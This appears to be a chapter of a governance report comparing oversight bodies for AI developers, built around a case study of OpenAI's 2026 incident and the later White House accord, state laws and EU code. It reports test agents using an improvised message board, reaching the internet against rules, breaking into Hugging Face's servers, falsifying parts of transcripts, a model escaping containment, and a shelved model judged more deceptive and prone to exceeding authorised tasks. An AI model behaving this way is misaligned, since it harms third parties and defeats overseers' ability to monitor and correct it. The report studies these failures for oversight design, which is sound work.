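A regulator could keep the strengths of the banking model without employing all the examiners itself. It could appoint outside evaluators, pay them from a levy on developers, give them a legal right to stay and let them publish. It could limit each evaluator to a few years and stagger their terms, so that nobody grew too comfortable and the team kept its knowledge of the company's systems. A second team would still need to repeat some of the evaluators' checks without warning, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

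## One company's safeguards under strain: OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI had no resident examiners in the first half of 2026, so when its models misbehaved in internal tests, its own staff had to notice, tell someone with authority and get the tests stopped. That took nearly eight weeks, and by then the models had broken into another company's systems.

### A warning about monitoring

Months before the break-in, two employees emailed senior executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The two employees said OpenAI took no extra precautions, according to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the investigation, *美媒：OpenAI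 AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). Employees also said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved.

Some staff raised concerns about security even before ChatGPT came out in 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

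The emails, their dates and the names of the executives who replied are not public, so outsiders can't tell how specific the warning was. But the two employees were right on the main point. OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning were not running on the tests that went wrong. The executives could have switched those monitors on or held the tests back. The Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards, could also have stepped in if it knew of the warning, but whether it knew is not public.

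### What staff saw between May and July

The tests measured how well models could hack. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and relied on isolating them from the internet to prevent harm. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What staff learned | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | No known action; whom the team told is not public |
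| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of shared software | The security team took the software offline and repaired it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data |
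| 19–20 July | Another alert led responders to the agents, and then to evidence linking them to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face, then went public on 21 July |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, after the tests had resumed. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's customers were unaffected. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

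The decision of 27 June looks worst in hindsight. Two weeks before the break-in, the responders had already worked out that agents were passing messages to one another and using shared software to get around the network. OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons. The staff may have thought that hacking in a hacking test meant the test was working. That would be an understandable mistake, and a written rule about when to stop might have prevented it.

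On 5 July the security team intervened, but it mostly treated the problem as damage to software. The leaders of the response did not understand that the agents had a message board or why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and responders had described it in June. The leaders could have kept the tests switched off, but they restarted them without that knowledge.

OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the monitoring it had by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors since the incident to catch the kind of behaviour it found there. The company is also slightly inconsistent about how much blame it accepts. It concedes in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in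 the shorter account, published the same day, it writes "should have".

The committee's power to halt a release was of little use here, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. The committee could still have demanded better safeguards for the tests, but there is no public record that it knew about any of the signs before 20 July. There is also no indication that outside evaluators had access to the tests while they were running.

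### Shutting the models down

OpenAI moved quickly once it had made the connection. On 20 July staff blocked the hacking test entirely. By 23 July they had reported shutting down all work with that family of models, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. But staff had missed one version from the same family, which they found and shut down four days later.

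The teams involved reported regularly to senior executives. OpenAI says in its technical report that the Safety and Security Committee was part of the review of the investigation and the repairs. It doesn't disclose when the committee first heard of the incident or whether it asked for any changes.

OpenAI had also shown that it could stop a model before anyone outside the company was hurt. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Those failures came up while people were using the model for their own work, whereas the hacking tests involved tens of thousands of agents, far more than anyone could follow without automatic monitors.

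### Six days on site

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the agents behaved. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher arrived on 29 July for a planned two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, the second time to give them more complete records after they pointed out gaps. They eventually had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning.

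METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. It also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This is a problem for AI auditors, who usually treat such records as evidence of what a model did.

OpenAI's account of the agents' motives emphasizes their search for answers online, while METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored. OpenAI could have written its report alone, so it deserves some credit for inviting a second opinion from people who might disagree with it.

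The investigation had serious limits, though. Charnock and colleagues point out that the investigators could not question the model involved or examine OpenAI's infrastructure data directly. OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation process and its planned repairs. METR's brief therefore did not cover why an executive turned down a warning about monitoring, or what happened to the information a team had in May. These are the most important governance questions, and nobody independent has publicly answered them.

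METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models during the investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR is satisfied that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report mentions. Any evaluator who needs to be invited back is under pressure, and the investigators are unusually frank about this. They say they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their choices in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

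The investigators arrived after the danger was over, so they could not have stopped anything. Their influence came from the report they published on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

### The pauses of August and September

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. The company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. Eight days later that run was still on hold, and OpenAI described "significant cost and delays to frontier research" without giving figures.

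On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. The company's safety framework requires adequate safeguards for such a model even during development, so the August pause was partly a sign that the framework worked as intended. But OpenAI has not said whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the pause, whether any executive resisted it, or what part the Safety and Security Committee played.

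The second pause followed the escape of 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet and OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, so at least part of the delay was probably technical. The safety staff had clear authority to stop a run by then, but the failed switch limited their ability to use it.

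OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It moved frontier training into offline environments and had its strongest models look for ways out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found new routes to the internet and new ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. It is much better for OpenAI to find such gaps itself, but the results give little reason to think it has found them all.

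### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, during the pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

This is the clearest case that year of a safety team's work changing a release. Staff tests produced bad results, and executives acted on them before any customer had used the model. The Safety and Security Committee could have blocked the release on its own authority, but nobody has said publicly whether it had to or whether it was asked. Nor has anyone disclosed how far the model fell short, so outsiders can't tell whether this was a close call.

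It is also hard to judge how much OpenAI sacrificed. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it went without a new model for perhaps a month. That is a real sacrifice for a company competing closely with Anthropic and Google, but a much smaller one than abandoning Astra altogether.

### Three researchers dismissed

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The newspaper later named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

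OpenAI repeated this publicly on 9 October. It said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies, that its work required a high degree of trust, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said the company's stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

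OpenAI has not said what information the dismissed employees shared, who received it or which policy they broke. Without those details, an outsider can't decide between the two accounts, and both could be partly true. A company that invites evaluators has to control what they receive, and an employee trying to help an investigation could still break the rules. An independent reviewer could settle much of this privately by comparing the messages with the policy and with METR's terms of access. The committee would be well placed to arrange that review, but there is no public sign that it has done so or that it knew about the dismissals beforehand.

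In May and June, OpenAI staff had information that didn't reach the right people. The dismissals may have made this problem worse, even if OpenAI had a good reason for them. The three researchers fear that what the company said about their dismissals has made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. The risk is greater because, six weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI announced pilots that restrict whom some outside evaluators may talk to.

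### What the new controls repair

Most of the controls that OpenAI introduced between August and November address a specific failure from earlier in the year. The monitors had not covered the hacking tests, so the new monitoring requirement applies to tests as well as training. Under the 30-minute rule, on-call staff would need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they apparently needed one to stop it. This change makes it much harder to accept an odd result without scrutiny.

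OpenAI also promised clearer rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run. If an agent used an improvised message board again, the team that saw it should know whom to tell. How well this works will depend on details the company had not published as of August.

The November controls deal mainly with the problem of 20 September. On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its *Safety* news page. Nine days later it described an automatic stop for training jobs. According to 日本時事新聞, a job now halts if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

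None of these controls would clearly have changed what happened to the two employees' emails. The emails reached executives, who wanted to release the models on time and rejected the warning. A rule could require executives to send the Safety and Security Committee any safety warning they reject, along with their reasons, but OpenAI has not announced such a rule.

### Did the safeguards fail or work?

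A critic could say that OpenAI's safeguards failed until outsiders were harmed, and everything up to 20 July supports this. Executives had been warned, one team had seen agents on the internet, on-call staff had let a test continue, and the security team had repaired the software without understanding what the agents were doing with it. The final discovery was also partly luck, because the alert of 19 July came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems and was unrelated to Hugging Face. Without that activity, Hugging Face might have made the discovery first, because its investigators had already found an OpenAI address.

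A defender could reply that the safeguards worked once OpenAI recognised the danger. The company shut down a whole family of models, paused training twice and shelved a release, all of which lost it time against its rivals. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for this view, because the tests found the problem before the model had harmed anyone outside the company. The September escape supports it only in part. OpenAI noticed within minutes, whereas in the summer it had taken weeks, but it had known about the danger for two months and still had neither a sealed environment nor a working switch.

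Outside pressure makes it hard to give OpenAI's own governance full credit for what the company did after July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August and that other states asked it to preserve documents. By then, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests, so the whole industry was under scrutiny. Executives under that pressure might well have paused training even if nobody on their staff had asked them to. A costly delay made without outside pressure would be stronger evidence that the company's governance works. Kolter's testimony in May that the committee had twice requested a delay may be such evidence, but the reasons for the requests are still secret.

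The critic has the better argument, because recognising the danger was part of what the safeguards were for. But the defender is right that OpenAI's executives gave up things they wanted once they accepted there was a problem. There is much less evidence about what would have happened if they hadn't, since it isn't clear that the committee could have stopped the training.

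## What laws and the White House accord require

OpenAI adopted most of the safeguards it had in 2026 voluntarily. Since September, a voluntary accord with the White House has set out which bodies the leading American developers should have, and laws in several places partly overlap with it. Governments now expect these companies to have people who check safety controls and a senior person who is responsible for them. Most governments also want some outside scrutiny. Companies can still decide whether to have an ethics board.

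### The accord's four layers

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It asks each company for four layers of controls and audits:

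1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
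4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The line about breaking into other systems follows the disclosures of such incidents by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

None of the four layers mentions an ethics board, and it is hard to see where one would fit. The accord covers whether a company's controls work and leaves the company to decide what to build or sell.

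The wording sets a lower bar than the list suggests. In the passages quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), both the internal team and the external auditor must establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If it designs a monitor to read one in every thousand of a model's actions, and the monitor does so, an auditor could truthfully report that it operates as intended. The accord doesn't clearly call for anyone outside the company to judge whether one in a thousand is enough.

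The second layer also gives one team two jobs that internal auditors try to keep apart, checking for problems and getting them fixed, so the team will soon be checking its own fixes. The drafters may have thought of this team as internal audit, since the fourth layer refers to "internal and external auditors", but they gave it some of management's work.

How much the accord changes depends on the company. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories already had several of these practices. OpenAI, for example, already had safety staff, a committee of directors that could halt a release, and plans for outside evaluators.

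### Five deadlines

The September text had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan lists five commitments, and each leaves something important undecided.

| Deadline | What each company promised | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whom the team reports to |
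| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must be finished |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent committee of directors to review compliance | Whether the meeting has to happen |

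The committee meeting is the least firm of the five. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that the companies "will aim to have" the committee meet by then.

The order of the deadlines is also awkward. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check. If the directors meet on time, an auditor hired at the end of December will have had about a month to work, but even a quick unscheduled internal audit takes six to eight weeks. At their first meeting, the directors will therefore probably have to judge the company's compliance from what its own managers tell them. That is tolerable at first if the auditor attends a second meeting, but there is no date for one.

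The December statement also has the internal team "monitor model safety" instead of checking the controls, which was its job in September. A company could therefore meet the deadline by renaming its safety team.

### Penalties, standards and publication

The White House announced no way to enforce the accord, Duball reports. Trump called it "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're really going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Rivals have a motive to expose one another's failures, but they can't see inside one another's test environments. They also have a reason to keep quiet, because a scandal at one company makes regulation of all six more likely.

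The task force may supply some pressure. It started work in October with a 120-day deadline, which falls in February, and told developers to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Neither the accord nor the December deadlines give it the power to issue fines or orders. But a government has other ways to put pressure on a company, and the six firms may not want to risk them.

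The accord also has no audit standard. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI audits, argues that the text leaves open who is qualified to do one, what makes an auditor independent and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls, agrees to a narrow assessment of them and then issues a favourable report. The accord does not clearly rule this out. Desai has an obvious interest in rules that favour accredited firms like Schellman, but the example is realistic, because accountants had a similar conflict of interest at Enron.

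For now, the company being audited chooses the test, and it has many standards to choose from. AIUC-1 combines certification with technical tests of AI agents, and a new version sold with the accountants' professional body includes quarterly retests. A company could instead have its management system certified, or invite METR to spend months studying its training runs. All three could arguably count as the third layer, although directors would learn very different things from each. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so companies could lose this freedom to choose.

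Publication is the least developed part. The roadmap is the only one of the five December items that the companies promised to announce. An auditor could find serious weaknesses and report them to the committee without customers or the public learning of them. Even New York City's weak law on hiring software requires employers to post a summary of their bias audits.

### Illinois requires the audit by law

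Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, similar to the third layer of the White House accord. The accord's audit is a promise to the president, not a legal requirement.

The Illinois audit is also better defined than the accord's in one respect, because the auditor measures the company against a statute and a written framework rather than whatever the company intended. It is still a compliance review, though, with the usual weakness that a company can easily follow an undemanding framework.

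SB 315 is unusual in requiring an outside audit. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to undergo annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### California and New York rely on disclosure

California's replacement, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and develop the most compute-intensive models. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A company that used no outside evaluators can apparently comply by saying so.

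SB 53 doesn't require a committee of directors, an internal audit function or an external audit. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices, but the company chooses them. The law has stronger requirements for sharing information. Developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, which outsiders otherwise rarely hear about. They must also give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report a serious danger, and must pass those reports to the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. This could help an employee whose manager has rejected a warning, but a quarterly report could arrive too late to affect a test that is already running.

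The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. The largest developers would hardly notice a penalty of that size, and the publicity would probably hurt them more.

But SB 53 could make parts of the accord enforceable. Developers must follow the frameworks they publish, so if a company's framework says an external auditor will check its controls every year, California can penalise the company for not hiring one. A company can avoid this by leaving the accord out of its framework, or by changing the framework later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A director who wants to know how seriously a company takes the accord could ask whether its framework includes the four layers, and if not, why not.

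New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the accord's first deadlines. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments have since brought it close to California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish a framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act does not require companies to have an external auditor or a board risk committee.

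In the hospital example, either law would give the company a reason to hesitate on Friday, because releasing a model that exceeds the limit in its own published framework could be a violation. The accord would add a committee that should hear about it, but neither the laws nor the accord would stop the release.

### The EU code assigns the jobs

The European Union's code sets out in the most detail how a company should organise itself. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and the code is the simplest way for a developer to show that it meets the Act's requirements for the most capable models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show that it complies by other means.

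Commitment 8 comes closer than any of the American laws to requiring the bodies compared here. A company can meet it by giving oversight to a committee of directors, such as a risk or audit committee, making a named executive responsible for monitoring the risks, and assigning assurance to someone like a head of internal audit. Another "suitable independent body" can take on oversight instead, so a sufficiently independent ethics board might conceivably qualify. The company needs external assurance only "as appropriate". The commitment also covers matters other than structure, such as protecting staff from retaliation when they raise concerns.

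Under a different part of the code, developers must have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and failed to find a qualified evaluator. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could matter quite a lot.

Developers send their frameworks and detailed reports on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, but they only have to publish summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office is therefore better placed than most outsiders to notice when a company documents assurance that it doesn't carry out in practice.

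Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A company can easily pay a $1 million fine, but losing its European customers would hurt its business. The Commission's power is much less clear over a model that a company uses only internally, outside Europe.

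### A start, or self-policing

Supporters of the accord mostly defend it as a first step. "This is a start", Mark Zuckerberg told reporters after the meeting. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, sees the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

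Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, is sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and points to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. The courts may impose some of that liability anyway. Duball notes that a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in alleges that the company violated a Californian law on computer access.

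Trump has defended self-policing by saying that models are so complex that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into them. But the accord calls for external auditors, and the evidence so far is against his claim. Small teams from METR and Redwood Research found new weaknesses in the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI within about three weeks, and restricted access hinders outsiders much more than complexity does.

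Supporters can fairly say that the accord produced specific deadlines within ten weeks, which is quick compared with AI legislation. But critics are right that every layer depends on a company choosing to do it well, and the companies that most need checking are the least likely to do so. Congress is unlikely to change that soon. Trump opposes federal legislation, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, described the ideas in an earlier congressional report on AI as "rendered obsolete" by the technology.

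One of the signatories wants to go much further. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed federal legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators inside the company. The government could block training runs it considered too risky. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

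The proposal would fix two of the accord's main faults. Developers could no longer opt out of scrutiny, and someone outside the company would have the power to order a stop. The 60-day wait would also help, because it is about long enough for an unscheduled audit, so auditors could report before the stronger model was used to develop its successor. Much would still depend on issues that are also problems for the accord, such as who picks the evaluators and what they may publish.

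David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic was seeking rules that suit it. The criticism has some merit, because Anthropic already hosts METR and compulsory evaluators would therefore cost it less than a rival starting from nothing. But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs, which suggests that holding back competitors is not the company's only aim.

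## How the tools compare and how to combine them

A developer that follows both the White House accord and the EU code will have most of the bodies compared here. Whether these bodies keep people safe depends largely on how information moves between them, because those that know the most usually have the least power. The table describes a typical version of each body, and some companies' versions are better or worse.

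| | Ethics board | Safety team | Board risk committee | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can it see? | What the company shows it | Raw test results, logs and models | Executives' papers, plus whatever it asks for | Nearly everything, if the directors insist | What the contract allows |
| Whom does it answer to? | Usually executives | Executives | The full board of directors | The board of directors | The client, and sometimes a regulator |
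| What can it stop? | Usually nothing | Some training and tests, rarely a release | A release, if its charter allows | Nothing | Nothing |
| How fast does it act? | Days to months | Minutes to weeks | Days, if somebody calls a meeting | Six weeks to a year | Weeks to months |
| Who pays for it? | The company, sometimes through a trust | The company | The company | The company | Usually the company |
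| Who can dissolve it? | The company | Executives | The board of directors | The board of directors | The company, by not renewing the contract |

No body in the table both knows the models well and has the power to stop a release. The safety team knows the models best, and the risk committee usually has the most power. The bodies differ least in their funding, because the company pays everyone who checks it except a few evaluators such as METR.

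### Which tool for which problem

A safety team is best placed to find a dangerous capability. It can test unfinished models, read the raw results and pause some runs within minutes. Its main weakness is that it mostly finds what it thought to look for, so the best second check is an outside evaluator who designs separate tests. In the hospital example, the head of product could plausibly call one test faulty, but that would be much harder if the evaluator had also got the model into a simulated hospital network by a different method.

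Ethics boards are suited to judging products that are harmful but lawful. Suppose a company plans an AI companion for lonely teenagers and designs it to keep them talking as long as possible. The model has no dangerous capabilities, the product breaks no law and staff have followed every procedure, so the safety team and the auditors could approve it in good faith. Only the ethics board is responsible for asking whether the company should sell it. Axon's ethics board kept face recognition off body cameras this way. But it could do nothing about the Taser drones, so an ethics board also needs directors who will listen to it.

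Internal audit is the natural choice for finding controls that exist only on paper. The safety team may have built the control and believe it works, and the directors may have seen only the policy. An auditor can compare the access logs with the approvals and find a model that nobody reviewed. Embedded evaluators can do this too, and they found weaknesses in the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But internal auditors are still there six months later to check whether anyone fixed the problem.

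Only the board of directors can overrule a chief executive who overrules warnings. A risk committee is the right tool for this, provided that internal auditors or staff tell it about the warnings. The committee also needs a milder option than dismissing the chief executive, such as requesting a delay. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and had to take him back. The company's present committee has twice requested a delay and, according to its chair, met no pushback. If the directors side with the chief executive, nobody else inside the company can do much, though a regulator or a public report might still help.

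### What companies promise

Few companies have publicly committed to this range of tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention something and 100% for an exemplary commitment. These are the scores on the five criteria that matter most here:

| Company | Internal audit | External auditors | Committee of directors | Escalation after incidents | Staff speaking up |
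|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 75% |
| Amazon | 0% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 10% |
| Magic | 0% | 10% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
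| Naver | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi, Naver is a South Korean internet company, and Magic and Cohere are smaller model developers.

OpenAI is the only company that scores at least 50% in two of the first three columns, and no company does so in all three. Microsoft scores highest on internal audit because its framework mentions the company's independent internal auditors, though it isn't clear that they examine AI risks. Anthropic scores 75% for external auditors because it promised a compliance review roughly once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

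All 12 companies score 0% on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Some of the study's scores are already out of date. Anthropic's October 2026 terms for METR partly made such a promise. The study also used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, but the February 2026 version dropped the promise to pause development unilaterally.

The scores also measure written promises, and companies may do less or more than they promise. xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally contains them. Google and Meta presumably have internal auditors whom their frameworks don't mention. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped to write G42's framework, so G42's high scores call for some caution.

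A company that copied the best governance promise from each of its peers would score 75% for governance, while the median company scores 20%. This gap is wider than in any of the study's other three areas. The study plausibly suggests that this is because banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors, while nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from AI. If that is right, most developers that wanted these bodies could have them fairly soon.

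### Three checks with the same blind spot

The usual argument for having several bodies is defence in depth, meaning that if one misses a problem, another may catch it. How much this helps depends on whether the bodies fail for the same reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with two extremes. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, they will fail 10% of the time, just as a single safeguard would. The paper is about techniques for making AI models safe, but the same arithmetic applies to committees and auditors.

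Suppose a developer has a safety review panel, an ethics board and a board risk committee, and each misses 30% of serious problems. (The figures are invented.) If they miss problems independently, only 2.7% of serious problems will get past all three.

Now suppose all three rely on the same report from the testers, and 20% of problems never make it into that report, so none of the three can catch them. Each body also misses 12.5% of the remaining 80%, which is another 10% of all problems. Each still misses 30% in total, so a company that measured the three bodies one at a time would notice no difference. But the share of problems that all three miss is 20.2%, more than seven times as high as before.

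| Arrangement | Calculation | Problems that everyone misses |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 2.7% |
| Three checks that share a report | 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.125 × 0.125 × 0.125) | 20.2% |
| Four checks that share a report | 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.125 × 0.125 × 0.125 × 0.125) | 20.0% |
| Two that share a report, one with its own source | (0.2 × 0.3) + (0.8 × 0.125 × 0.125 × 0.3) | 6.4% |

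Adding a fourth body that reads the same report changes almost nothing. It helps much more for the risk committee to stop relying on the report and send internal auditors to read the test logs. The committee still misses 30% of problems, but it is now equally likely to miss a problem whether or not the report mentions it, and the share that all three bodies miss falls to 6.4%.

Dung and Mai argue that a safeguard that fails in different conditions from the others can be more useful than a more reliable one that fails when they do. The example supports this, since the three bodies together would miss only about 13% of problems even if the committee's own source missed 60%.

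Catching a problem prevents it only if executives act on the warning. The three bodies that share a report catch 79.8% of problems. If executives act on only 40% of what they hear, the company prevents 0.798 × 0.4, or 32%, of all problems. If they act on 90%, it prevents 72%. At the 40% rate, giving the committee its own source of information raises the share prevented only from 32% to 37%, and perfect detection would raise it only to 40%. A company whose executives ignore most warnings should therefore fix how it responds before it adds another check. At OpenAI, two employees had correctly spotted the gap in monitoring, and executives rejected their warning.

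The example treats all problems as equally serious and assumes that executives' willingness to act never changes. In practice, executives probably find it harder to dismiss a warning that two bodies reached from different evidence, so separate sources may improve the response as well as detection. Companies don't know the exact size of their blind spots, but they could estimate it roughly by reviewing problems that surfaced late and counting how many were missing from the reports directors had read.

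### Separate sources of information

The nuclear industry requires its layers of protection to be independent, so that a single cause can't defeat several at once. Plant operators can, for example, use safety equipment of different designs or from different manufacturers, in case one has an unknown fault. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends the same principle for AI but cautions that AI systems can fail in many more ways than reactors, and that the chance of failure is harder to estimate.

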